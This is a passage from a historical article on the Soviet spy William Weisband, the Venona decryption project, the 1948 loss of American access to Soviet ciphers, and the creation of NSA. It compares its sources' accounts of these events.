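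Weisband started as a courier. A former girlfriend told the FBI that he delivered and collected packages on a fixed schedule, sometimes from people he had never met, and that he said "they" would kill him if they knew he had told her. In Benson's version, she met him at a New York dance hall in late 1937 or early 1938 and sometimes waited in a car while he met a contact she could not see. In the 2003 paper, the relationship takes place in Los Angeles and she accompanies him on secret deliveries. Benson's version, the earlier of the two, fits better because Weisband worked in New York until 1941.

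New York police arrested Weisband in November 1938, the year he became an American citizen, for harbouring an illegal immigrant who called himself John Frank Pollock. Their landlady had complained about unpaid rent, although the two men seemed to have plenty of cash. The charge against Weisband apparently lapsed. Pollock disappeared after his release. The FBI came to believe he was a Soviet intelligence officer living under a false identity, but never found him.

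Weisband moved to California in 1941 to take over an agent, Jones Orin York, who worked for the aircraft manufacturer Northrop. York had been selling information since the mid-1930s. His previous handler had torn a photograph of the child actress Shirley Temple in two and given York one half. In August or September 1941 a man came to York's apartment in Hollywood with the other half and introduced himself as Bill. York remembered the surname as something like "Vilesband".

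For about a year, Weisband and York met in bars and restaurants and on Sunset Boulevard. Weisband brought lists of what Moscow wanted, chiefly aircraft specifications, armaments, radar and electronics. York photographed documents, including the specifications of the P-61 night fighter, and estimated that he was paid about $1,500 in total. Weisband took notes in Arabic in the margins of newspapers.

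The FBI could check part of York's account. He initially dated the first meeting to 1940, then remembered that it came a month or two before he bought a camera with about $250 that Weisband had given him. Agents found the shop's record of a Contax camera sold to York for $257 on 15 October 1941.

### Army service and the ZVENO telegrams

The Army drafted Weisband on 1 September 1942 and commissioned him in the Signal Corps the following April. He told a classmate, Arthur Levenson, that he was going to Arlington Hall. Levenson had served there as an enlisted man and was surprised that it would accept someone with Weisband's foreign background. "They should have listened to me," Levenson said in 1980, after he had retired from a senior post at NSA.

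After a course at Arlington Hall in June 1943, Weisband went to London for several weeks and then to North Africa and Italy. There he helped French forces secure their ciphers and met Colonel Harold Hayes, who ran the Army's signals intelligence in the Mediterranean. Peake writes that Weisband served the KGB throughout, but Benson and Schindler say that Soviet intelligence "reactivated" him early in 1945, which implies a break. The best evidence on this period is three KGB telegrams that mention an agent called ZVENO, Russian for "link".

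New York sent this telegram to Moscow in June 1943, on the 26th according to Benson and on the 23rd according to the 2003 paper. ZVENO had spent four weeks learning Italian at a place in Virginia whose name ended in "-ington". He expected to leave the United States in the first half of July and reach Britain by the end of the month. A KGB officer would meet him in London with the words "Hullo, Bill. Greetings from Grigorij", and ZVENO's reply would mention the West Coast.

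Weisband was at Arlington Hall from 3 June to 6 July, left the country on 17 July and arrived in Britain on the 29th. Grigorij was the first name of Kheifits, the KGB's chief in San Francisco. The fit is close but not perfect, since on 26 June Weisband still had ten days of his course left. His Army records also do not name the language he studied. The school trained translators of German, Japanese and Italian, and Benson inferred Italian because the German course took seven weeks and the Japanese eighteen.

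On 30 August 1944, Soviet intelligence officers in New York reported to Moscow that the wife of an agent called VOLUNTEER had heard some news of ZVENO, probably from ZVENO's brother. The news itself is unrecoverable. Weisband came home two weeks later. In 1995 Benson could not identify VOLUNTEER, but by 2003 he and Schindler had identified the wife as Lona Cohen, later a well-known Soviet spy in Britain. She was working as a nanny for the family of the jeweller Harry Winston, whose firm employed Weisband's brother Mark as a salesman.

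On 16 February 1945, Moscow cabled New York that Soviet naval intelligence had reported that ZVENO would be waiting for a meeting at nine in the evening on 24 February. Benson at first could not explain why the navy would know this. Later a CIA official recalled Weisband saying that he had interpreted for a senior Soviet naval delegation in the Mediterranean. The KGB officer Aleksandr Feklisov also described in his memoirs meeting an American officer from Arlington Hall that February in New York. Feklisov disguised the man's identity, and Benson and Schindler believe that he mixed in details of a second agent.

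In 1995 Benson rated the identification only "possibly", because another student of Italian might have matched the first telegram. The 2003 paper and the NSA's booklet on Venona both treat it as certain. The Winston connection is the strongest reason for the change, because it links ZVENO's brother to Weisband's through a family that had nothing to do with the Army. The naval explanation is weaker because it rests on one acquaintance's memory.

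None of this helped to catch Weisband. NSA did not issue its best translation of the first telegram until 1979, twelve years after his death. Benson suspects that by then the analysts knew too little about the case to recognise him.

### What he could learn at Arlington Hall

Rowlett needed a Russian linguist, and Hayes, who had returned to Arlington Hall to run codebreaking operations, sent for Weisband. Weisband reported for duty in late October 1944. Rowlett noticed that he had not had the usual counterintelligence check, but Hayes vouched for him. Weisband seems to have started in the Romance languages section and moved to the Russian section around January 1945. He stayed on as a civilian after the war.

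The Russian section's precautions were meant to keep outsiders away and offered no protection against a colleague who was authorized to be there. Early in 1944 the section worked behind wooden screens seven feet high, and its chief, William Smith, sat beside the only opening so that he could watch everyone coming and going. The staff locked up their Russian dictionaries at night.

Weisband probably did not translate Venona messages, although Peake writes that he did. Benson describes Gardner as the only American translator on the KGB telegrams in those years, and according to the 2003 paper, Weisband was not part of the project. He taught Russian, worked on Soviet military messages and later helped run a unit that scanned unenciphered messages. But he was probably the best Russian speaker in the building, so people in other units consulted him and had little reason to wonder why he was there.

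His colleagues remembered many ways in which he could have learned about Venona:

- Gardner said that Weisband stood behind him and looked over his shoulder while he worked on the telegram listing the atomic scientists in December 1946.
- Ruby Roland, the section chief's secretary, typed most of its reports. Weisband often sat with her or read over her shoulder, and asked her to show him anything interesting.
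- Ray VanHouten, who supervised codebreakers in the section, briefed senior officials in 1947 with charts and actual pairs of messages in depth. Weisband would come up afterwards and ask how the codebreakers had solved them. VanHouten did not think he caught on very quickly.
- Phillips and others made up a practice problem for new staff, with an imitation KGB message in depth with a trade message. Weisband helped the trainees to solve it.
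- In early 1948 a new member of Rowlett's staff prepared a monthly report on the state of all the codebreaking programs, for Hayes alone. Weisband asked for a copy and assured her that he had always seen it. She refused. Her predecessor, she learned, had let him read it because he did not have enough work to do.

The practice problem may have been the most damaging of these. Weisband would have seen from a glance at Gardner's worksheet that the Americans were reading a KGB telegram from 1944. But to help a trainee with the practice problem, he had to understand that two messages shared the same additive, the secret on which the whole program depended. According to Benson and Schindler, the KGB officer Yuri Modin later confirmed that Weisband reported what he had learned at Gardner's desk.

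It is less certain how Weisband got documents out. Phillips thought he could easily have taken papers home, photographed them overnight and returned them in the morning, since nobody kept a close check, but no one saw him do it.

Batvinis stresses that Weisband could warn Moscow that its wartime telegrams were becoming readable, but could not usually say which agents were in danger. Gardner's translations contained cover names, most of which Arlington Hall had not yet identified. Weisband's access also shrank after 1948, when Arlington Hall began to divide up its Russian work because some officials suspected a spy.

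### What others could see

Much of the evidence against Weisband looks obvious now, but it was scattered among people who did not compare notes.

| Warning sign | Who could see it, and when |
|---|---|
| No new security check before he joined | Rowlett and Hayes, 1944 |
| Visits to other work areas, requests for reports | Many colleagues, from 1945 |
| Referring to the Russians as "we" | Some colleagues, at the time |
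| Generous spending and large parties | His guests, including section chiefs |
| Gambling and heavy drinking | Some colleagues; he admitted the size of his losses only in 1950 |
| Arrest with an illegal immigrant | New York police, 1938 |
| Contact with a suspected Communist Party official | FBI, 1948; Army intelligence, September 1949 |
| False biography | Not discovered until after his suspension, in some cases decades later |

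The cash had a plausible explanation. Weisband's family had been in the jewellery business, and he talked of an inheritance. He sold rings, bracelets and watches at work from a chamois bag, most of them for less than $100. In 1947 he bought a new Buick and drove it to Los Angeles, telling Roland that he would resell it there at a profit. He gave a party for the heads of all the sections and their secretaries. This was a lot for someone of his rank, but people liked him, and nobody seems to have asked where the money came from.

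His friendships also protected him. Hayes was a friend as well as a patron. Maurice Klein, an assistant to Rowlett who later became NSA's director of personnel, was best man at Weisband's wedding. When the Army investigated Weisband's background in early 1950, it interviewed Rowlett as well as Klein and another friend, and found nothing against him.

Hindsight may have colored some of these memories, since Weisband's wandering about and asking questions was a nuisance in 1947 and came to seem sinister only after 1950. Most of his former colleagues told Benson that nobody had suspected him. But Oliver Kirby, who ran the Russian section in the late 1940s, told Benson that two people at Arlington Hall had secretly reported to Army intelligence, probably in 1949, that they doubted Weisband's loyalty and suitability. Kirby said the Army restricted Weisband's access somewhat as a result.

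The lack of a proper background check was a clearer failure. Army rules required codebreakers to be American citizens and gave preference to people born in the country. Weisband had held a clearance since April 1943, so Hayes was not admitting a complete unknown. A proper investigation in 1944 might still have found the New York arrest, which was in police files and involved an unidentified foreigner. His false birthplace would have been much harder to detect.

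General suspicion did not lead anyone to Weisband either. When Arlington Hall lost its access to important Soviet ciphers in 1948, its codebreakers began to worry that there was a spy among them (Gonzalez 2020). Clarke and Rowlett both thought a spy was likely. Rowlett recalled that the official inquiry instead concluded that Soviet security officers had noticed their own mistakes, but Benson could not find any record of that inquiry. A Navy study in October 1948 also found no clear evidence of a leak.

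### From Sabatini to York to Weisband

Venona eventually exposed Weisband through Amadeo Sabatini, not through the telegrams about ZVENO. Sabatini was an Italian-born American who had been a miner and had fought in the Spanish Civil War. FBI agents had seen him with Kheifits in San Francisco in 1943. In 1949 the codebreakers found him in the KGB telegrams as NICK, and the FBI questioned him. He said, among other things, that he had been York's handler.

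York appeared in the telegrams as NEEDLE. In the autumn of 1943 he delivered five rolls of film about a new fighter, the XP-58, and needed $800 towards a house. These messages could not directly identify Weisband, because he had stopped meeting York a year earlier. The codebreakers read only one KGB telegram from 1941, and only a few words of it.

It is unclear when York became a suspect. According to Peake's review, Gardner had identified NEEDLE by 2 February 1948. If so, the FBI waited more than two years to question York. In notes from the end of 1949, Kirby connected York with Sabatini but gave York's cover name as PETE. That suggests the analysts were still sorting out the case, and it favours Benson's chronology, in which Sabatini's questioning in 1949 led to York.

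FBI agents interviewed York in Los Angeles on 10 April 1950. He told them about Sabatini's predecessor, the man with the torn photograph, and picked out Weisband's picture. The FBI had the picture from an earlier inquiry into Weisband's Communist contacts. York later pointed Weisband out in a crowd outside a federal building.

On the day of York's interview, Weisband had his last meeting with the KGB and received almost $1,700, according to Benson and Schindler. He had already asked for asylum in the Soviet Union because he feared a search for a spy at Arlington Hall, but Moscow did not agree until that month.

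Wesley Reynolds, the FBI's liaison officer, brought the news to Clarke on 12 April. Clarke, now a general, headed the Army's codebreaking agency, but Weisband had moved in 1949 to the new Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), which shared Arlington Hall and became NSA in 1952. The FBI questioned Weisband on 9 May 1950. He denied spying or removing secret papers, but admitted losing $25,000 of his inheritance to gambling. AFSA suspended him on 12 May. It also suspended his wife Mabel, an employee whom Benson considers completely innocent, and she soon resigned.

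### Prison for contempt

Weisband went to prison for disobeying a grand jury in Los Angeles that was investigating communism and Soviet espionage on the West Coast. The accounts agree on what he did but not on when:

| Event in 1950 | Benson (1995) | Benson and Schindler (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared before the grand jury | 12 August | 12 July |
| Arrested for contempt of court | After his appearance, undated | 16 August |
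| Convicted | 1 November | 21 November |

The later dates fit together better, because the grand jury had told Weisband to return in a week and he did not appear. He served a year at the federal camp on McNeil Island in Washington state. In March 1951, a government loyalty board found reasonable grounds to think him disloyal, which ended any chance of his return to federal work.

The government never charged Weisband with espionage. Kirby told Benson that AFSA was glad to be done with the case and to avoid publicity. A trial might have revealed that the United States was breaking Soviet ciphers. It would also have been a strange trial, because York could testify only about aircraft secrets from 1941 and 1942, and the FBI had no witness to anything Weisband had done at Arlington Hall. Weisband never confessed. In 1953 he recognised a photograph of York but refused to talk about him.

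AFSA's silence also made it harder to work out what Weisband had betrayed. The FBI never interviewed Gardner, Phillips, Grabeel or Roland, who could have described his access. Even Lamphere, Gardner's contact at the FBI, told Benson that he knew nothing about the case. NSA's security office did not learn the details of York's evidence until 1960, ten years after York gave it.

The KGB defector Anatoli Golitsyn added some support in 1962. He remembered a discussion at KGB headquarters ten years earlier about reviving a valuable agent who had worked for an American ciphering or deciphering service, been in the Army, had a link to Alexandria in Egypt and served a short prison sentence. Benson wondered whether the description was "too perfect". In 1966 NSA considered asking Weisband to cooperate, and the FBI had no objection, but nothing came of the idea.

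Weisband sold insurance and lived in the Virginia suburbs near Arlington Hall. He died of a heart attack on 14 May 1967. Benson and Schindler write that a week later, a KGB officer who had come to reward him with a satchel of cash learned that he was dead. According to Batvinis, the KGB gave the money, $40,000, to his widow.

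## 1948: the loss of current Soviet communications

Weisband could betray more than Venona, whose codebreakers worked on telegrams that were mostly several years old. A separate and larger effort, BOURBON, read messages that the Soviet armed forces, police and industry were still sending. The codebreakers called the loss of the BOURBON systems in 1948 "Black Friday", but Venona continued until 1980.

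### What BOURBON read

In June 1945 the US Navy proposed working with the Army on Soviet ciphers, and two months later Britain joined them. According to *American Cryptology*, an internal NSA history of the Cold War, the two countries agreed to share their methods of attack, the messages they intercepted and any parts of codes and ciphers they recovered. They started with the Soviet Union's wartime ciphers and got some help from German codebreakers they questioned.

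According to NSA's *The Days of BOURBON*, the name BOURBON was official for only about a year, until the British-American signals intelligence agreement of 1946 absorbed the project. American analysts kept using the word for anything Soviet until December 1947, when "the Russian problem" began to replace it. Historians still use BOURBON for the systems lost in 1948.

By early 1948 these systems were giving Washington "a remarkably complete picture" of Soviet military strength and security, according to Hatch and Benson's *The SIGINT Background* (2000), a short history of codebreaking in the Korean War. Benson and Schindler call BOURBON a "second ULTRA", after the wartime intelligence from high-level German ciphers. Outsiders cannot check the comparison, because NSA has released very little about the systems or the messages. In 2017 NSA released *Beyond BOURBON* (1995), an internal history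 by Michael Peterson, but blacked out the text under the headings that name COLERIDGE, ALBATROSS, LONGFELLOW and POGODA (Russian for "weather").

A 1948 KGB memorandum, drawing on papers from Weisband, is one of the more specific public descriptions of what the Americans learned. It listed the location of Soviet forces, the capacity of various industries and work on atomic energy. Some of this information came from messages that the Soviet Union had not enciphered, so not all of it was the result of codebreaking.

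Britain supplied much of the codebreaking skill, and the United States did most of the processing. Britain also had more listening stations in more places. Colonel Hayes, the head of the Army's codebreaking agency, estimated in 1948 that as much as 70 percent of the intercepted Soviet messages still came from British sources. The Americans relied mainly on British transport to bring copies from London until January 1948, when they started their own air courier service. American codebreakers had worked at GCHQ since 1945, but the two countries formed their first combined team only in December 1948, when three Americans joined GCHQ's Meteorological Party.

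The Americans were trying to intercept more for themselves. In the first half of October 1948 they assigned 548 of their 824 listening positions to Soviet signals, though many of these had no operator. By January 1949 the United States had installed 874 positions but staffed only 372. Peterson estimates from these figures that about 233 were copying Soviet messages.

### Several months of losses

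Many accounts put the loss on a single day. According to StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2003), the Soviet Union and its allies changed all their codes, ciphers and procedures on Friday, 29 October 1948. Coldspur gives the same date for a "massive, synchronized overhaul". But Hatch and Benson write that the systems went silent in rapid succession over several months, none of them at the end of a week, and that the codebreakers called the losses collectively "Black Friday". Benson and Schindler also reject the single day and describe a gradual loss that began in mid-1948 and eventually took all five of the top systems. These are different from the five systems that analysts had distinguished in the Venona telegrams.

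The evidence from 1948 supports the account in which the Soviet changes were gradual. By July, Weisband was already asking the KGB to have Moscow change its ciphers less quickly. The Navy's codebreaking office finished a memorandum on the possible causes by 26 October, three days before the supposed sudden change. In January 1949, an American security committee referred to "various successive" Soviet measures during the previous year. Peterson's headings also fit this account, since one describes ALBATROSS replacing COLERIDGE, "but not for long".

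A chapter heading in NSA's 1995 history of Venona gives another date for Black Friday, 20 December 1949, which was a Tuesday. The nickname was probably in use before any of these dates were attached to it.

Moscow moved much of its military communication from radio to telegraph lines and buried cables, where foreign listening stations could not pick it up. For messages still sent by radio, it introduced new cipher machines and enforced stricter procedures. The codebreakers therefore had fewer important messages to work on, and those were much harder to read.

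### What the Americans and British could still read

After Black Friday, Soviet ministries, research institutes and factories were still sending one another huge numbers of telegrams in plain Russian. Many went by radioprinter, a teleprinter connected by radio. In the basement of Arlington Hall, engineers built equipment that recorded these signals on punched paper tape and printed the Russian letters on it. The website CrimeReads therefore goes too far, at least about capabilities, when it describes the West as "almost entirely in the dark" about Soviet military capabilities and intentions.

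The changes in American staff during 1948 give some idea of how the work shifted. These figures from Peterson cover the Army and Navy codebreaking centres in Washington:

| Americans working on Soviet messages | December 1947 | Change by December 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| All processing staff | 675 | up 59 percent |
| Codebreakers | 269 | down 5 percent |
| Traffic analysts | 104 | up 50 percent |
| Linguists | not given | up 131 percent |

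The codebreakers had "only backlogs to clean up". Britain increased the number of its codebreakers working on Soviet messages by 40 percent rather than making similar cuts.

Arlington Hall's plain-language team grew from 16 linguists in December 1947 to 111 a year later. This growth was only partly a response to the losses, because the plain-language work had begun earlier. GCHQ had run a section for it in Ryder Street, London, since September 1946. Arlington Hall started a special series of reports in January 1948, and in April GCHQ proposed a joint effort. British and American officials agreed on the terms at a conference in London that July.

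Individual factory telegrams were usually trivial, but analysts learned from thousands of them which plants reported to which ministry, who ran the plants and how centralised the Soviet economy was. The Americans also discovered from similar messages that Moscow was sending wartime Lend-Lease equipment to Mao's army in China. Such messages were unlikely, however, to contain military orders or the Soviet leadership's plans.

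Analysts could also learn from the pattern of radio activity without reading the messages, a method called traffic analysis. In July 1948 GCHQ judged that some signals from the Black Sea belonged to a naval exercise with up to nine submarines. Low-level air force messages also remained useful. By December, information on Soviet flights in Europe was reaching Washington within a few hours after the flights were scheduled.

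### The argument over a leak in 1948

Officials disagreed about the cause from the start. The Navy memorandum of October 1948 concluded that the Soviet Union was most probably making routine improvements to its security. It said that Soviet officers might have hurried the changes because of things they could observe, without inside knowledge of British or American success.

In November the board that oversaw American signals intelligence considered four explanations from its British counterpart:

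1. The Soviet Union was preparing for war.
2. It was carrying out a methodical programme to improve its security.
3. It had temporarily taken systems off the air to correct defects.
4. It was reacting to a leak.

The British ruled out preparation for war but could not choose among the other explanations. Hayes told the board that he strongly suspected a leak. Captain Joseph Wenger, who led the Navy's codebreakers, thought planned improvements by the Soviets were the most likely cause. Neither man knew that Weisband, whom Hayes had brought to Arlington Hall, was a Soviet spy.

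The board's security committee decided on 21 December to assume that Moscow had learned of the codebreakers' success. Its report of 11 January 1949 stated that nobody could establish the reason for the Soviet measures with certainty. The decision was a sensible precaution, because wrongly assuming a leak would do much less harm than ignoring a real one.

This record complicates Rowlett's memory of an official inquiry that blamed the loss on the Soviets discovering their own mistakes. The committee assumed the opposite. Rowlett may have been thinking of the Navy memorandum, which came close to the conclusion he remembered.

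A new directive on 14 January required each codebreaking task to be kept as separate from the others as the work allowed. Each progress report would cover only one field, and a security clearance would no longer entitle its holder to see everything or to learn how the codebreakers had achieved their results. These rules addressed practices that Weisband had exploited, for example by reading a monthly report on all the programs. In April the British and Americans also agreed to separate Russian work from non-Russian work, but this would have done little to stop Weisband, who already worked on Russian material.

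Someone outside Arlington Hall could also have learned enough from its reports and translations to warn Moscow. Peterson notes that in 1948 the reports sent to other departments still contained a great deal of technical detail. In April, the CIA and other users also gained access to raw translations. Lieutenant General Stephen Chamberlin, the Army's intelligence chief, complained that "too many people are receiving such information".

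### How strong is the case against Weisband?

The best evidence against Weisband comes from KGB archives and became available only in the 1990s. According to the memorandum quoted by Benson and Schindler, in one year he supplied many valuable documents about American work on Soviet ciphers and on unenciphered radio messages. The KGB then took "a number of defensive measures", which its officers credited with considerably reducing American codebreaking. The memorandum does not name the ciphers or describe the measures.

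The public text comes from notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, made in the archives, and outside historians cannot consult the original file. The officers who wrote the memorandum also had a reason to exaggerate what their agent had achieved. But their account is hard to dismiss as an empty boast, because they knew that the Americans were studying both enciphered and plain messages, and they were right that American codebreaking had declined.

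The memorandum's date is uncertain. Benson and Schindler give only the year, while some accounts say February 1948. If February is correct, the "defensive measures" came before most of the losses that began in the middle of the year, and the memorandum can describe only earlier changes. A date later in 1948 would fit the American records better.

In July 1948, Weisband asked his KGB handler to have Moscow slow its cipher changes so that they would not expose him. This request is stronger evidence that he was at least part of the cause of the loss, because he was unusually well placed to compare the systems he had reported with those going silent. He could still have mistaken a planned change for a response to his reports, but his fear makes most sense if Moscow was acting on them.

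The timing makes it somewhat difficult to blame Weisband alone. Benson and Schindler believe that Soviet intelligence reactivated him early in 1945, yet the main systems remained readable for another three years. Moscow may have needed time to produce and distribute replacements. The reference to one year of documents also suggests that most of his material arrived shortly before the changes. Either could explain the delay, but neither has direct support in the American records.

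Moscow's response was also incomplete. It knew from Weisband that the Americans were reading unenciphered messages, but many radioprinter links still carried plain text when AFSA took over the work in 1949. Enciphering every factory's telegrams would have been a huge job, so the KGB may have had to choose which ones to protect.

The earlier warnings described in the previous section are a less convincing explanation for the loss. Those of 1944 and early 1945 concerned diplomatic messages and captured codebooks, and they came more than three years before the loss. They may, however, have made Moscow more willing to believe Weisband.

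Planned modernisation is a more serious possibility. The Soviet Union would eventually have replaced its wartime cipher systems even without a spy, and the use of cables suggests a broad programme rather than a repair of a few weak ciphers. If Moscow replaced only the systems that the Americans could read, a leak identifying those systems would be the obvious explanation. NSA has not released enough to show whether Moscow also replaced the others.

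Other agents could have contributed to the losses. *American Cryptology* lists Philby, Maclean and fellow spy Guy Burgess among the obvious suspects, but says they knew only the general outlines of the work. Philby took up his liaison post in Washington in 1949, too late to have started the losses from there, although he had received GCHQ reports earlier. According to CrimeReads, Philby and Weisband were probably both responsible, while Peterson thinks one or both of them probably told Moscow.

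NSA's own writers differ in how confidently they blame Weisband. *American Cryptology* calls him "a very likely contributor", and *The Days of BOURBON* says he was "probably" the source of the warning. Benson and Schindler consider his guilt beyond doubt, while admitting that "hard evidence was scarce". There is very strong evidence that he told the KGB about the codebreaking, and good evidence that Moscow changed some systems as a result. There is much weaker evidence that he caused the loss of all five systems, or that they would have stayed readable for long without him.

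### Why the old telegrams survived

Venona survived because the Americans had kept copies of the wartime telegrams, which the duplicate pad pages had left permanently vulnerable. Even if Weisband had explained the flaw perfectly, the KGB could have used new pads to protect only later messages, not the copies already in Virginia.

By 1948 the KGB also had few duplicate pages left to replace, because it had used up most of them before Weisband joined the Russian section. Only the link with Canberra still used them that year.

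The codebreakers could also keep working on BOURBON messages intercepted before the changes, but the information in them lost its value much faster than Venona's. An order moving an air regiment might be worthless after a few weeks, while the name of a spy in an atomic laboratory was still valuable five years later. Moscow's changes therefore did far more damage to BOURBON than to Venona, even though Weisband could betray both.

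Knowing about Venona still helped the KGB. It could warn agents, move them out of reach, or try to follow the investigation, but the KGB could not stop Gardner from reading more of the telegrams.

### Could the codebreakers have given warning of the Korean War?

Washington had no specific warning when North Korean troops invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Benson and Schindler connect the lack of warning with Black Friday, because commanders used to daily Ultra intelligence now had no inside information on Communist plans. The Soviet Union had armed the North, and President Truman and his advisers assumed that Moscow had directed the attack. If the Americans had still been reading high-level Soviet military messages, they might have noticed the preparations.

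That depends on what the messages contained, which nobody has shown. Soviet officers might have arranged the most sensitive matters in person or by cable. If Moscow used its diplomats or the KGB, their messages were protected by one-time pads, which by then had no duplicates. BOURBON would not have exposed those messages even if all five of its systems had survived.

Korea was also a low priority. The United States had placed Korea outside the area it planned to defend in the Pacific. In the month before the war, according to Hatch and Benson, Japan and Korea together were item 15 on the second of two lists of intelligence requirements. AFSA had two half-time codebreakers and one linguist working on North Korean messages. The Army had about 200 such messages on hand and had processed none. Its only two available Korean linguists were at a language school in California and had no security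 clearances.

American listening stations did pick up some clues. A Soviet network near Vladivostok sharply increased its interception of South Korean communications after 21 February 1950, then stopped on 15 May. The Soviet Union also began sending large shipments of bandages and medicine to North Korea and Manchuria in February. These facts look ominous only because an invasion followed. When AFSA reviewed them with other signs early in 1951, analysts still found no clear evidence that an attack had been imminent.

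In 1952 AFSA reviewed unprocessed messages from June 1950 and found none that would have given warning of the invasion. One of the earliest messages about the war was dated 27 June, two days after the invasion, and the Americans did not translate it until October. This is good evidence that reading the available North Korean messages sooner would not have provided warning. We can learn little from it about the effect of Black Friday, because analysts could not search Soviet messages in systems they were unable to read.

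AFSA adapted quickly once the war began. NSA's *SIGINT and the Pusan Perimeter* credits it with producing intelligence from North Korean communications within a few weeks, and with probably saving the American Eighth Army during its defence of the port of Pusan. The lack of attention before June was therefore a serious weakness, separate from anything Weisband had done.

China's entry into the war is a useful test of how much a warning would have helped. From July 1950 AFSA used Chinese civil messages to report that major army units were moving to Manchuria. One July message named the general who would command an intervention. In November the Americans intercepted an order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which Army intelligence calculated was enough for thirty divisions, and thirty divisions attacked later that month. American officials had received many other warnings, but decided that China was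 bluffing or had waited too long to make a difference. Hatch and Benson do not know how the leaders reacted to the intercepted messages themselves.

The loss of the BOURBON systems probably reduced the chance of a warning before North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The evidence does not show that these systems would have revealed the invasion, or that Washington would have acted on a warning.

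### The Brownell Committee and the founding of NSA

Korea contributed to the creation of NSA, which Benson and Schindler present as a result of this intelligence failure, but the argument for a central agency was older. A board under Admiral Earl Stone started discussing one on 25 August 1948, as the Air Force was preparing to set up a third codebreaking service beside those of the Army and Navy. Officials wanted to avoid the extra cost. Some also argued that attacking Soviet ciphers centrally made sense because Moscow controlled them centrally.

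The result was AFSA, founded in May 1949 with little money, not enough authority and, at first, no budget of its own. In April 1949 the board overseeing signals intelligence asked for $22 million and 1,410 more civilians, then cut the request to $11.6 million and 705 in June. The Secretary of Defense sent back the first proposal and rejected the second. After the invasion, the Defense Department approved 1,253 extra civilian positions in a single decision.

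Money did not give AFSA authority over the three armed services. It depended on them for intercepted messages and could not force them to stop duplicating one another's work. General James Van Fleet, who commanded the Eighth Army in Korea, complained that the United States had lost much of its wartime skill in intelligence through "neglect, disinterest and possibly jealousy". The State Department and CIA were also dissatisfied.

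Truman asked a committee under George Brownell, a New York lawyer, to study AFSA. In June 1952, the committee reported that AFSA might have been a "step backward" and recommended giving its director more power. Truman approved the reorganisation in October, and NSA replaced AFSA in November. Hatch and Benson consider dissatisfaction with AFSA's work in Korea a major reason for the change. Black Friday contributed by leaving AFSA with a weak Soviet program, but Weisband had not caused the divided authority that the committee wanted to correct.

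The new agency, NSA, did not quickly regain the access to Soviet communications that the Americans had lost. In the mid-1950s a committee under General Mark Clark proposed an attack on high-grade Soviet ciphers on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Ralph Canine, NSA's director, welcomed the prospect of more resources but wanted to study the chances of success before committing fully. In 1957 another panel advised NSA to continue some of the work but was pessimistic about the long-term prospects.

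## 1947 to 1950: from cover names to arrests

In the spring of 1947 Gardner read two KGB telegrams from December 1944 which showed that someone in the War Department General Staff had been passing highly classified information to Moscow. Arlington Hall now had evidence of espionage but no power to investigate it. A nineteenth-century law keeps the American armed forces out of domestic police work, as Hatch explains, so the Army needed the FBI.

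Arlington Hall could not safely report the discovery in its usual way, which was to paraphrase decrypted messages to hide their source. Benson and Warner point out that even a paraphrase of these messages would have given the secret away. Gardner therefore wrote special reports for a handful of senior officials. The first, dated 30 August 1947, was a study of the cover names found so far. One entry dealt with an agent whose cover name began with "LIB", possibly LIBERAL, and had earlier been ANTENKO, a slight misreading of ANTENNA. He appeared six times in messages from late 1944. A telegram of 27 November mentioned his wife Ethel, who was 29 and had been married for about five years.

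Within days Carter Clarke, by then deputy head of Army intelligence, asked Wesley Reynolds of the FBI for a list of KGB and GRU cover names. NSA dates this request to about 1 September 1947, as does Benson and Warner's chronology, so the 1948 date in their narrative must be a slip. The Bureau sent some 200 names, but few of them were in the telegrams, perhaps partly because KGB officers used different names when they met their agents. Bentley had known the KGB officer Iskhak Akhmerov only as "Bill", while the telegrams called him MER and later ALBERT.

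The FBI needed help because it had spent almost two years investigating the people Bentley named without catching any of them handing over secrets, and it could not use wiretap evidence in court. In 1947 a federal grand jury in Manhattan called dozens of those people as witnesses. Arlington Hall was unaware of the grand jury, and the FBI learned of the telegrams only when Clarke approached it.

According to Hatch, the Army helped the FBI on the condition that nobody would ever reveal the codebreaking or use the messages as evidence in court. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, accepted. His agents could use a decrypt to decide whom to investigate, but had to find other evidence for a trial.

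Cooperation was slow at first. Over the next year Reynolds received an unknown number of translations, some probably handwritten. Lamphere began to share the liaison work in the spring of 1948. On 19 October he met Gardner at Arlington Hall, and this work became full-time. Gardner gave him each new translation, and Lamphere brought back identifications and background in unsigned memoranda. By the end of 1952 he had received some version of every New York KGB telegram from 1944 and 1945 that the codebreakers had read.

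### How a cover name became a suspect

Decrypting a telegram did not usually reveal who the agents were, because KGB officers replaced their names with cover names before the clerk encoded the text. A few cover names were easy to identify. KAPITAN was plainly President Roosevelt. In 1947 Gardner worked out that KOMAR was Viktor Kravchenko, a Soviet purchasing official who had defected in Washington in 1944 and whom the KGB was trying to find. The KGB could also choose names carelessly. It called Boris Morros, a Hollywood producer, FROST, which is *moroz* in Russian.

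Most agents were obscure people, and identifying them took several steps:

1. Gardner and his colleagues collected every telegram that mentioned the cover name. They had to allow for changes, such as ANTENNA becoming LIBERAL in September 1944, and for the KGB's occasional use of one cover name for two people.
2. From these telegrams they extracted facts about the person's job, travel, family and access to secrets.
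3. The FBI compared the facts with personnel files, its own records and the statements of defectors.
4. Investigators tested each candidate against the remaining telegrams. Someone with the right job who had been in the wrong city on the relevant date could not be the agent.

If the FBI had a good candidate for a cover name and knew where that person had worked or travelled, Gardner could try the names of those places in the gaps of a partly read telegram. He and his colleagues also went back to old translations whenever they recovered more of the codebook. They reissued some important messages as many as eight times.

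Arlington Hall found the cover names ROBERT, DORA and PILOT in 1947. In November 1948 the FBI told Arlington Hall that they were Gregory Silvermaster, an economist in the federal government, his wife Helen, and Ludwig Ullman, who lived with them. Bentley had already described Silvermaster's group, so the FBI had candidates to test. The telegrams were written before she defected, so her statement could not have influenced them, and this makes the match between the two convincing. Ullman was presumably also the General Staff source who had alarmed the Army in 1947.

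Analysts sometimes matched a cover name to the wrong person. A footnote to one telegram of October 1944 identified BUMBLE-BEE as David Greenglass, a soldier at the Los Alamos atomic laboratory. Someone later changed the name by hand to Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist, and NSA says the correction is right. Footnotes often marked an identification as "probably" or "possibly". In the second volume of NSA's internal history, Benson warns that a name in the telegrams is not certain proof of secret work for Moscow. Some of the people named were public figures whose loyalty nobody doubted, and others might have been cooperating with the FBI.

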